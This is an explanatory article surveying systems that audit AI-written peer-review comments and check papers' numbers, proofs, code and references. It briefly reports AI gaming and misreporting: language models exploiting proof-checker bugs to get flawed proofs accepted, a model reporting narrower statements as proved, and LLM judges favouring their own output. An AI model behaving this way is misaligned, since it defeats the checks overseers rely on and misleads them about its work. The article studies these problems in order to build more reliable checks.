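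*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), which is about filtering proposed solutions to scientific problems, recommends first limiting how many valid items the filter may reject, then removing as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. The same priorities suit an audit of serious criticisms, because an author can dismiss a false comment but can't recover a deleted one.

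The value of a filter also depends on the share of comments that are true. If 27 of the 30 comments were true, the same audit would delete 2.7 true comments and 2.1 false ones. It deletes more true comments than false ones whenever more than 87.5% of the comments are true.

A fair comparison should audit the single model's comments too. Suppose the best single model writes 20 comments, 14 of them true. After the same audit, 12.6 true comments and 1.8 false ones remain, a precision of 88%. The audited pool still reports more real problems (16.2), but its precision is lower.

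Real auditors may be much weaker than the one in this example. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on 9,267 comments by human and AI reviewers, using expert judgments of which comments misstated the paper. An auditor's score is the percentage of the time it rates a randomly chosen false comment as less credible than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 50, and the filter above would score 80. GPT-5.5, reading the whole paper for each comment, scored 63 on reviews in language processing, 67 in machine learning and 68 in the natural sciences. Some of the expert labels were doubtful, which probably lowered these scores a little.

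The researchers' own system, PremiseCheck, matched GPT-5.5 at about half the cost. First, an LLM that doesn't see the paper rewrites the comment as a list of premises. A decision model then checks each premise against the paper and returns only the probability that it is true. The comment's score depends on its least probable premise. The rewriting step can introduce errors. In the language-processing reviews, 58% of the false alarms that the researchers examined occurred because a premise added to or distorted what the reviewer had written.

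Scores this low make automatic deletion risky, particularly because only 4.8% of the language-processing comments were false. Song, Yan and colleagues instead suggest flagging a few comments for a person to check. When PremiseCheck examined all of a review's comments together, the three comments it rated most suspicious per paper included a false one for 40% of the papers with at least one false comment, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5.

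### Choosing the auditor

The simplest way to audit comments is to have the model that wrote them check them in the same session. Its earlier reasoning is still in the context, however, so it may repeat any misreading of the paper. A new session removes that reasoning, but the model still has the same gaps in knowledge. Using a different model may help because it may not share those gaps.

Fixed rules can also help. For example, the pipeline could let an auditor drop a comment as already answered only if the auditor quotes the answering passage word for word. Ordinary software can confirm that the quotation is in the paper, but not that it answers the comment. *TADDLE* (2026), a system for detecting poor LLM-written reviews, requires its checking tool to fetch the section that the review mentions and return a direct quotation of at most 50 words. Demanding a quotation for every criticism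 would be a mistake, because nobody can quote what a paper leaves out, such as the missing hospitals.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared the choices of model directly, though not on scientific papers. Its 30 test artifacts were ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean and recorded in the logs as written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in total. The reviewers searched for these errors, a task related to auditing comments but different from it.

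The experiment had ten conditions with 90 review sessions each. Song excluded one run of uncertain origin and 14 failed calls. In the table's first two rows, the reviewer worked in the session that had produced the artifact, where the original request was still visible. In the last four rows, the reviewer saw only the artifact. The table omits four conditions in which a reviewer in a new session received both the original request and the artifact. F1 combines precision and detection rate into one score that is high only when both are high.

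| Reviewer | Detection rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second pass in that session | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| Same model, new session | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Only the second pass differed significantly from the new session, and it was worse. Starting a new session therefore had no clear benefit, and neither did switching to another model.

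The differences were larger between pairs of reviews. One new-session review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two new-session reviews by Claude. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so its advantage over the Claude pair may have come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than from using different models. The scoring may also have favoured the mixed pair, because Song's matching program compared comments with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 Claude reviews in the main comparison were in English.

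Claude did better on code (an F1 of 40.7%, compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4), while GPT-5.4 did better on tutorials (40.7%, compared with 24.5% for Claude). A paper is probably more like a tutorial, but that is a weak reason to choose GPT-5.4 as the auditor. An outside model also adds its own errors. About 9% of the other models' false positives seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that real tools or features did not exist.

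### Auditors that share a mistake or prefer their own text

An audit works least well on mistakes the auditor shares with the reviewer. Suppose four of the 12 false comments in the pooled report come from a mistake the auditor also makes. The auditor then keeps all four and removes 70% of the other eight, which leaves 6.4 false comments instead of the 3.6 that would remain if it removed 70% of all 12. Precision is 72% instead of 82%, and the four comments look more credible because they have passed a check.

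Such shared mistakes are likely in specialised fields. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of humans. Most of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms came from misunderstanding a subfield's conventions, losing track of long papers and supplements, or exaggerating minor issues.

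Combining different types of auditor may help. When Song, Yan and colleagues checked whole reviews at once, GPT-5.5 scored 67.8 and PremiseCheck 69.0 on the language-processing reviews. Averaging their rankings raised the score to 71.5, still well short of 80.

An auditor might also be too lenient with text from its own model. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that ranked answers to medical questions placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. But in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), only eight of 20 models favoured their own text, while nine marked it down and three showed no measurable bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that this bias is hard to measure because a model that writes better answers than its rivals is right to prefer its own.

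A judge's bias toward its own output seems to depend partly on recognising it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the bias was stronger when the judge recognised an output as its own, especially on programming tasks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) removed writing style by having ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared list. The models did not favour their own sets when the sets had no labels, but labelling a set as the judge's own raised its score, even if the label was false.

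A pipeline should therefore hide which model wrote each comment. That may not be enough, because knowing the writer's identity did not explain the bias in the medical study. Rewriting comments as plain premises, as PremiseCheck does, would also remove much of their style. None of these studies used paper reviews, so the size of the bias in an audit is unknown.

### DIAGPaper: surviving a rebuttal

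*DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around auditing each criticism. One agent reads the paper and writes questions suited to it, such as whether the results include error estimates. A separate reviewer agent takes each question and lists weaknesses. An author agent then examines the full paper and rates each weakness for validity and strength of evidence.

The reviewer and the author agent can argue over a weakness for up to three rounds. The system drops the weakness if its combined score falls below 0.4. In one example, a reviewer complained that a paper on antibodies had left out other training methods. The author agent pointed to the paper's justification of its choice, and the complaint scored 0.32, so the system dropped it. For that paper, 12 reviewers raised 36 weaknesses, and 14 survived. Across all the papers, about 40% survived.

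The last step ranks the remaining comments by severity, with a weight of 0.5 for the type of weakness, 0.3 for validity and 0.2 for evidence. A type counts as more severe if, across more than 15,000 conference papers, it appears more often in meta-reviews than in individual reviews.

To test the system, Zou and colleagues measured how well its output matched human criticisms that experts had judged valid.

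| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full DIAGPaper | 50.2 |
| Without the rebuttal | 45.2 |
| With fixed questions written by experts | 48.6 |
| Without the ranking | 48.5 |
| GPT-4o with no agents | 46.2 |

Removing the rebuttal hurt performance the most, and the system then scored slightly below a single GPT-4o. This is good evidence that the audit, not the number of reviewers, produced the advantage over a single model. However, the models are old, and the scoring penalizes the system for raising weaknesses that no human mentioned, even if they are correct.

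Three doctoral students judged 50 criticisms that matched no human comment, drawn from DIAGPaper and four other systems. They rated 88.9% of DIAGPaper's criticisms as valid and 71.4% of GPT-4o's, but Reviewer2, a single-agent system, also reached 88.9%. With so few criticisms per system, these percentages are very rough. DIAGPaper's main failure was asking for too much, such as large extra experiments outside the paper's scope. A rebuttal that tests whether the text supports a criticism won't remove an unreasonable demand based on a true observation.

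### PaperJury: a trial before any revision

Mistakes in an audit do more harm when software acts on the comments. *PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reviews a computer-science manuscript and then edits it. By default, three agents read the whole paper and list its problems. Fixed code, rather than a model, keeps the list and selects which problems need a trial.

Disputed major problems go to trial, where a defence agent argues against the criticism using the whole manuscript. A jury of other agents judges the criticism from the relevant passages and sees less of the original reviewer's wording. Code counts the votes. The jury can find that the criticism is invalid, that the system can fix the problem, or that only the author can, for instance by running a new experiment.

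The system then proposes edits for the fixable problems. Further checks confirm that each edit stays within its passage, breaks no cross-references and leaves the paper's main claims unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on 12 papers with expert judges, who agreed with 88.7% of its verdicts. The experts could judge 39 of the charges it rejected, and they thought five of those should have stood. Of the problems the system reported, 68% matched the experts' own lists of major problems, compared with 44% for a single LLM critic. The system also found 64% of the problems on those lists, while the single critic found 46%.

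They then removed parts of the system on six of the papers:

| Version | Agreement with verdicts | F1 for finding problems | Unsafe edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.1% | 0.649 | 2.9% |
| Without the trial | 72.8% | 0.642 | 5.2% |
| Without the protected list of claims | 85.7% | 0.632 | 11.2% |
| Without the checks on edits | 85.9% | 0.627 | 18.1% |

The trial greatly improved the verdicts but hardly affected which problems the system found, as one would expect of an audit. It added only about 15 minutes per paper, but the whole system took almost two and a half hours and 6.8 million tokens per paper. The single critic took about half an hour, so the comparison did not give both systems equal running time.

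### The Review Feedback Agent at ICLR 2025

The largest trial of an audit step used comments written by human reviewers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues built the Review Feedback Agent for the ICLR 2025 conference and described it in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025). The agent looked for vague criticisms, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. It then sent private suggestions to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

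The system made five calls to Claude Sonnet 3.5 for each review. Two agents separately read the paper and the review and drafted suggestions. A third merged their lists, a fourth checked the facts and quotations and deleted nitpicks, and a fifth put the result into a standard format. Processing each review took about a minute and cost around 50 cents.

Four automated tests then determined whether the reviewer would see the feedback. They blocked suggestions that only praised the reviewer, addressed the paper's authors by mistake, repeated the original comment or had the wrong format. If any test failed, the system started again, and after a second failure it sent nothing, which happened to 829 reviews. None of the tests checked whether a suggestion was true. The fourth agent was responsible for checking that, and it ran on the same model as the agents whose work it checked.

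Thakkar and colleagues randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. Of the 18,946 reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none, often because they were already good. If those are counted, at least 22.4% of the selected reviews changed, so the feedback clearly had an effect.

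It is less clear how much the reviews improved. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 cases, but the sample included only reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly.

The trial also provides little evidence about removing false comments. The agent had to be certain of an error and quote the passage that proved it, so it rarely pointed out misunderstandings. Most of its suggestions were for reviewers to be more specific.

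When the agent did point out a misunderstanding, the reviewer could use the correction to ask a better question. One reviewer had asked how the method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The agent pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset instead. An automatic filter would probably have deleted the original question as already answered.

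## Checking claims with code, algebra and literature search

An auditor that only reads the paper can repeat the same misreading it is supposed to catch. Calculations and retrieved documents can catch mistakes that several models share, because they are usually wrong for different reasons than a model's reading is. The benefit depends on how well the models already know the field and on whether the pipeline requires its agents to run these checks.

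### Why a calculation can add more than another reader

Suppose the results section of the hospital paper reports that the forecasts were right on 936 of 1,200 test days, while the abstract gives an accuracy of 87%. Two models may both accept the 87% because it appears in a confident sentence. A program that divides 936 by 1,200 gets 78% regardless of the wording. It will go wrong if it receives the wrong numbers or formula, but those mistakes have little to do with how convincing a sentence sounds.

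Pairing a model with a program can miss far fewer errors than pairing it with another model. Suppose two models each miss 30% of numerical errors, and the second misses 70% of the errors the first misses. Together they miss 21%. If a program that misses 30% for unrelated reasons replaces the second model, the pair misses only 9%.

A retrieved paper helps in a similar way. Every model in a panel may misremember what an earlier study found, but the text of the study doesn't depend on their memory. A model still has to read the text, so the check isn't completely independent of the models.

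Tools also introduce errors. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) gave 14 models plausible but false results from a web search, a code executor and a helper model. The models adopted the false results 68% of the time for the search and more than a third of the time for each of the other tools. The false results often replaced answers that the models got right without tools. An error from one tool can also carry over into another tool's output. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a case in which a model had the correct value of an identifier, but a web search returned a wrong one, and the code then used the wrong value to compute the final answer.

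### From a printed number to a verdict

Skepthical, the pipeline that Zubeldia and colleagues built, has several safeguards against feeding the wrong numbers to its code. It would check the hospital paper's accuracy roughly like this:

1. Two models from different companies list the numerical statements worth checking. For each one, they record the number as printed, a quotation of at least eight words that contains it, and one of eleven kinds of check, such as a percentage of a stated quantity.
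2. A program keeps the statements on which both lists agree. Another model then receives each quotation without the extracted number and states which number it finds there. If its answer differs, the program discards the statement.
3. The program selects a ready-made function for that kind of check, so no model has to write new code.
4. The function divides 936 by 1,200 and compares the result with 87%.
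5. The check fails, and a fixed rule sets the severity from the kind of check and the size of the gap.

An extraction mistake can make the check fail even when the arithmetic is correct. If the extractor takes 1,044 correct days from the row for the training data, the division gives 87% and the program confirms a false claim. If it misreads 936 as 986, the program gets 82% and wrongly flags the correct 78% in the table as an error. If it doesn't select the sentence in the abstract, the program never checks the claim.

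The safeguards make the last of these mistakes more likely. If two models independently listed 80% of the important numbers each, only 64% would appear on both lists. Skepthical partly makes up for this by having another model read the whole paper for numerical problems the code missed. It labels these findings as not mechanically verified.

### The other three modules

The mathematics module starts with a model that extracts the central equations and plans how to check them. A model from another company checks that the planned code matches the paper. It also compares formulas taken from the literature with their standard forms, because algebra software can confirm a derivation that starts from the wrong formula. The software then tests whether the two sides of an equation are equal, including by evaluating them at ten random values of the variables, and a separate program checks the units.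 A model then combines the results into a verdict of pass, fail or uncertain.

The citations module checks whether cited papers support the claims they are cited for, unlike systems that only check whether a reference exists. It picks one important statement for every 10,000 characters of the paper under review, up to ten, and downloads the papers those statements cite from the preprint server arXiv. A model then compares each statement with the cited paper, using no other evidence, and decides whether the paper supports the statement, supports it weakly or partly, contradicts it, or is unrelated. A second pass adds up to three statements that look suspicious.

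Skepthical's general-issues module has no tools. Two models review the paper with a checklist, a third reads it without one, and further model calls merge the results. Because Skepthical combines models from three companies as well as using tools elsewhere, it is harder to tell how much the tools contribute.

### Twelve reviewers and 357 planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues made three altered copies of each of their 30 preprints. Each copy had four planted errors, one each in citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. That makes 12 errors per paper, except for one astrophysics paper that had too few equations for the three mathematical errors.

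One subtle error misquoted another study's result as 16.5% instead of 14.3%. One clear error mentioned "preliminary checks" that appear nowhere in the paper, and a blatant one changed 14 dwarf galaxies in an abstract to 140. All the preprints appeared after every tested model's training cutoff.

The twelve reviewers were Skepthical, three public systems, six single-model reviewers and two versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The single-model reviewers were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each set up once with a one-sentence request and once with a prompt of nearly 6,000 words based on Skepthical's instructions. The two versions of Claude Code used the same short and long prompts. Claude Code could run Python and algebra software and download papers, but it did not have to.

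The panel of three judge models decided by majority vote whether each planted error had been detected. When the panel was unsure, one judge rechecked the verdict against the full paper, and these rechecks reversed 2.7% of all verdicts. One of the researchers also judged 132 of these cases by hand, all from a single paper, and agreed with the panel on 127. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected.

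To check for false positives, Zubeldia and colleagues had GPT-4.1 pick out the definite complaints, or flags, in each review of an unaltered paper. Models given the cited papers judged the citation flags, code tested the numerical ones, and a panel judged the general issues. The panel's members agreed with one another much less than the judges of planted errors did. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked the mathematical flags, so the same mistake in that module could produce a false flag and then confirm it.

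### Skepthical against the best single model

In the table, the false-flag rate is the share of a reviewer's flags on unaltered papers that the judges considered clearly false. The concise prompt was tested outside the main comparison. It used 471 words to name the four types of error and give a brief example of each.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | False flags, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, machine learning |
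|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 8.7% | 63.9% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, concise prompt | 68.9% | 17.1% | 76.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 61.3% | 3.4% | 81.1% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 53.3% | 5.2% | 72.2% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code, full instructions | 61.0% | 3.5% | 73.3% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 2.8% | 76.7% | 4.0% |

In astrophysics, Skepthical scored 9.3 points higher than the best single-model reviewer, a statistically significant lead. In machine learning it scored 4.4 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.5 with the concise prompt found about as many errors as the whole pipeline. Skepthical led it by only 1.7 points in astrophysics and 0.6 in machine learning, and neither lead was significant.

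Skepthical's advantage in precision is less certain than it looks in the table. The concise prompt produced many more false flags, which could be a good reason to prefer Skepthical, but in astrophysics the extra ones were mostly about mathematics, where Skepthical's own module checked the flags. The numbers behind the rates are also small. Across all 15 machine-learning papers, Skepthical raised about 4 false flags and GPT-5.5 with the full instructions raised 9.

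The choice of model mattered most. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 led Gemini by 49 points in astrophysics and 53 in machine learning. The full prompt helped the weaker models most. It raised Gemini's detection rate by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning, but GPT-5.5's by only 1 and 17. Two small models that other researchers had trained on conference reviews or to find errors in papers found less than 3% of the errors in either field.

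Skepthical cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes per paper. A single-model review with the full instructions cost an average of 55 cents and took about two minutes, so four of them would cost less than one Skepthical review. Zubeldia and colleagues did not test a group of single-model reviews, and they point out that they can't attribute Skepthical's gains to its design alone.

### Optional tools often go unused

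Skepthical's clearest advantage in astrophysics was in citation errors. These are the detection rates there by type of error, with the full instructions for all three reviewers:

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude Code | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% |
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% |

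The other systems in the main comparison each found at most 26.7% of the citation errors, and GPT-5.5 with the concise prompt found 28.9%. Claude Code could download the same papers as Skepthical, but its logs show that it never did, whereas retrieval was a fixed step in Skepthical.

With the full instructions, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers, which probably explains its lead on numbers. It never ran the algebra software, although the prompt encouraged it to. With the one-sentence request, which didn't call for tools, it wrote no scripts and found fewer errors in both fields than a single call to the same model with the same request.

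In *ToolFailBench*, Soni (2026) found similar problems outside paper review. Across 1,000 tasks in fields such as medicine and law, some models skipped a tool they needed, and others called it but ignored the result. The best of 19 models used tools properly 86% of the time. A fixed retrieval step prevents models from skipping retrieval. To catch ignored results, the pipeline also has to check that the final verdict follows from the retrieved text.

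Retrieval doesn't account for all of Skepthical's lead on citations. Its astrophysics reviews reported 21 of the 45 planted citation errors, but the citation audit identified only 11 of the 45 (24%), slightly below Claude Code's rate without retrieval. The other ten appeared only in other parts of the reviews. Most of the errors the audit missed were in statements Skepthical never selected for checking, so checking more citations might help more than using a better model to check them.

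In machine learning, Skepthical lost its lead on citation errors. It found 53.3% of them, while GPT-5.5 found 57.8% and Claude Code 60.0% with the full instructions. To find out why, Zubeldia and colleagues had Claude classify the planted citation errors. Claude judged that a reader who knew the field could reject 14 of the 45 in machine learning without opening the cited paper, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics.

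That explains only about a quarter of the single models' improvement. They also did better on the errors that seemed to require the cited paper, probably because they remembered more of the machine-learning literature. Compulsory retrieval is therefore most worthwhile for specialised or recent work that the models are unlikely to know well.

### Why mathematical complaints need extra checks

Mathematics flags were the least reliable. The judges rejected 30% of the stronger systems' mathematics flags in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of their flags about general issues. These rates are approximate because they also depend on using Skepthical's module as the judge.

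The mathematics audit, which uses algebra software, found only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors reported in Skepthical's astrophysics reviews. The models that read the whole paper found most of the others. The numerical audit found 27 of the 36 numerical errors, perhaps because percentages are easier to turn into calculations than derivations are.

Full proofs are harder still to check. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors. Even after eight runs of GPT-5.4 mini, two checking methods each missed about 40% of the known errors and raised several other flags per paper, some of which may have been real errors that nobody had reported. The better method first rewrote each proof as short units with explicit assumptions and conclusions, then checked each unit separately.

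A proof assistant, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated assumptions, can give much stronger evidence. *KAPPA* (She and Wang, 2026) used language-model agents to translate statistics papers into the language of one such assistant, Lean. Translation carries the same risk as extracting a number, because Lean can accept a correct proof of a statement that the paper doesn't make.

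For example, one of the test papers claims that a single constant C keeps a certain variance below C/n for every sample size n. If the translation allows a different C for each n, the statement becomes easy to prove and nearly worthless. A separate agent therefore compares each translated statement with the paper before the proof begins. The system then records a digital fingerprint of the statement so no agent can change it unnoticed.

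She and Wang tested the system on three published papers with known errors, withholding the corrections from the agents. The system found the error in all three, at the step identified in the correction. When they gave the same model the papers and Lean without this workflow, it classified fewer results correctly on the longest paper, and it reported as proved some statements that were narrower than the paper's.

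This kind of checking is slow and fairly expensive. Checking a short test paper with six results took 82 minutes and cost $14.54. It also doesn't give complete certainty. *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) notes that language models have exploited bugs in proof checkers to get flawed proofs accepted.

### FactReview: running the authors' code

Some claims can't be checked from the paper alone. If the hospital team had released its code, running it might show that it drops some hospitals. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that extracts a paper's claims, checks them against the literature, the derivations and the experimental design, and runs the authors' code where it can. A program then uses fixed rules to label each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified.

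This study comes closer to the equal-resource comparison that is missing for Skepthical. Yue and colleagues limited every system to 60 minutes and 10 million tokens per paper. They also gave two general coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the same checking instructions as FactReview. FactReview and Codex both ran on GPT-5.5. The comparison covered 300 papers, mostly in machine learning.

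| System | Problem claims found | Problem claims wrongly approved | Sound claims approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one call | 43.7% | 29.6% | 76.8% |
| Claude Code | 68.9% | 16.8% | 80.4% |
| Codex | 70.6% | 15.3% | 81.7% |
| FactReview | 76.4% | 6.8% | 77.6% |

FactReview approved fewer than half as many problem claims as Codex, but also slightly fewer sound ones. This is good evidence that a fixed workflow can beat a capable agent with the same tools and instructions. However, the list of claims came from FactReview's own extraction step, which human annotators then corrected, so the test may slightly favour FactReview. The systems also had equal limits but may not have used equal amounts of computing.

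Part of the gain came from using ordinary software for the final decision. When an LLM made that decision instead, using the same rules and evidence, the share of problem claims wrongly approved rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. Among the checks, the literature search mattered most, and removing it lowered the detection rate for problem claims by 14.6 percentage points.

Running code was less productive. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code. FactReview set up the software for 19 of them, completed an experiment for 14 and obtained usable evidence for 8. A result counted only if its dataset, measure and model matched those in the claim, which guards against the same mistake as reading the wrong table row. On the 28 papers, running code lowered the share of problem claims wrongly approved from 8.0% to 6.5%. The total cost averaged $14.40 per paper with a completed experiment. Across all 300 papers, model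 calls alone averaged $3.20 per paper.

Code that runs successfully can still reveal a problem with a paper's claim. One paper claimed that written instructions controlled the appearance of 3D city scenes. FactReview ran the program with "university campus" and then with "industrial district", and both times the program passed the same description to the part that draws the scene.

### ScholarPeer: searching for missing comparisons

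A literature search can also find what a paper leaves out. In machine learning, reviewers often complain that a paper omits an important baseline, meaning an existing method that the new one should beat. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) presents a pipeline built largely around this problem.

One agent summarises the submission, and another searches for related work in several rounds. It accepts only preprints and papers from leading conferences that appeared before the submission. A "historian" agent turns the results into a short account of how the field developed. A "baseline scout" separately looks for the methods that currently perform best on the paper's tests and lists those the authors omitted. Other agents then pose about ten questions on novelty and technical soundness and answer them, with search available for the novelty questions. A final agent writes the review.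 For the hospital paper, the scout might find a stronger forecasting method than the one in the appendix.

Goyal and colleagues tested ScholarPeer on 1,786 submissions to the ICLR conference from 2020 to 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with access to web search, compared pairs of reviews without knowing which system had written each one. The fairest comparison is between ScholarPeer and a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, since both use the same model and search tool. Some of these comparisons were ties.

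| Quality judged | ScholarPeer preferred | Single model preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Technical accuracy | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| Constructive value | 73.9% | 21.1% |
| Analytical depth | 66.1% | 25.5% |
| Assessment of significance | 71.9% | 14.8% |
| Overall | 70.0% | 29.1% |

The judge clearly preferred ScholarPeer's reviews overall but rated them hardly more accurate. Giving the single model search made little difference. It won 26.1% of the overall comparisons without search and 29.1% with it. In a test on 200 papers against another multi-agent system, removing the baseline scout reduced ScholarPeer's win rate from 85% to 76%, and removing the questions and answers reduced it to 59%, so the questioning seems to have mattered more than the search for baselines.

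These results measure a judge's preferences, and a review that names specific missing methods may look impressive even if those methods fit the paper poorly. Goyal and colleagues did not report how many of the suggested baselines were relevant or how many important ones the scout missed. On 100 papers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.53 with those of human experts. Experts who compared the reviews directly preferred ScholarPeer's, but they saw only 20 papers for each competing system.

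The date limit applies to the search but not to Gemini's training data, which may already have included other researchers' responses to a paper from 2020. ScholarPeer also made about 20 model calls per review, costing about $1.20, and Goyal and colleagues did not give the single model the same budget. The judge's explanations suggest that a competing system was sometimes better at finding contradictions within a paper.

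Some other systems judge novelty without writing a full review. In *NoveltyScope* (2026), agents argue for a lower and a higher novelty score before another agent chooses one. Compared with direct scoring, this reduced the average error from 1.48 to 1.26 with Gemini and from 1.22 to 1.16 with Qwen3, but the test's design makes it hard to attribute the difference to the agents. *OpenNovelty* (2026) compares each claimed contribution with the full text of earlier papers and quotes the relevant passages. Its developers have published reports on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions, but so far there is only a preliminary analysis of the reports' quality.

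## Checking references

The works a paper cites are easier to check than the ones it leaves out. Publishers and preprint servers register the title, authors and date of most of what they release, so software can confirm many references without judging the science. Journals miss most false references. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 2,241 biology preprints with untraceable references into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the false references remained in the published versions.

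### Existence, details and support

A checker can test whether the cited work exists, whether the reference describes it correctly, and whether the work supports the sentence that cites it.

İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, gives an example of a cited work that probably does not exist. A survey of language models cites a demonstration paper by "The AI Guy", but İlter found no trace of it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing-education papers, gives an example of a reference with wrong details. The title and venue belong to a real paper, but none of the listed authors, all prominent in the field, wrote it. The hospital paper has a reference that does not support its claim. The reference's details may all be correct, but the earlier study contradicts the finding that the introduction credits to it.

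A reference to a nonexistent work can be hard to distinguish from a reference to a real work with wrong details. One reference in İlter's audit names ContrastiveMix, a real method, but gives it the wrong subtitle, authors and topic. İlter calls this mixture a chimeric reference and counts it as fabricated, but counts a real paper with a slightly altered title as an error. Other researchers count a reference with any wrong field as fabricated, so their figures aren't directly comparable with İlter's.

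### How common fabricated references are

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes the audit's method. The team checked the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed number or a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. They counted a reference as fabricated if its identifier did not match the cited work and its title appeared in no major database.

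The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and for early 2026 (the first seven weeks) it was one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The true rates are probably higher, because the team did not check another 28.5 million references that had no identifier, and an invented reference may well lack one.

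Zhao and colleagues searched for the titles of 111 million references from four archives. Some real titles always fail to match, so the researchers took the failure rate before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the increase. By August 2025, the estimated share of false references was 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, an archive for social science and law. That implies about 147,000 false references in these archives in 2025.

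The two audits disagree widely about biomedical papers. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means roughly one false reference for every seven papers. Topaz's team found one affected paper in 458 that year. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound, but their method can't identify which references are false. Anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would therefore inflate it. The true rate is probably between the two estimates.

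AI conferences have also accepted papers with fabricated references. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and confirmed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Hallucination Detector* that each of these 53 papers had passed three to five expert reviewers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with fabricated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of them were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these conferences.

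A faulty checker can also flag real references as fabricated. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language models led nowhere. İlter withdrew the figure in November, after a reader's question prompted a second look. The original program had read the references from PDFs, where lost spaces joined DOIs to the words after them, and it had extracted nothing from 16 of the papers. None of its 939 "phantom" citations was a fabrication. When İlter read the reference lists from the papers' source files instead, he found 13 fabricated references among 9,012 (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers.

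The rate of hallucinated references may have fallen since then. In late November 2026, the headline of Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) suggested that they "may be a thing of the past". Better writing tools could be one reason. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from dedicated academic search tools and found almost no false ones, because these tools retrieve real papers first and use code to verify each citation. But the large audits end in early 2026 or earlier, so they can't show whether the rate has fallen.

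### How a checker works

Suppose the hospital paper cites a 2021 article on emergency admissions by "Mike Smith", and the journal lists the author as "Michael Smith". A careful checker would handle the reference in five steps:

1. It finds the reference list, splits it into entries and labels the title, authors, year and venue in each.
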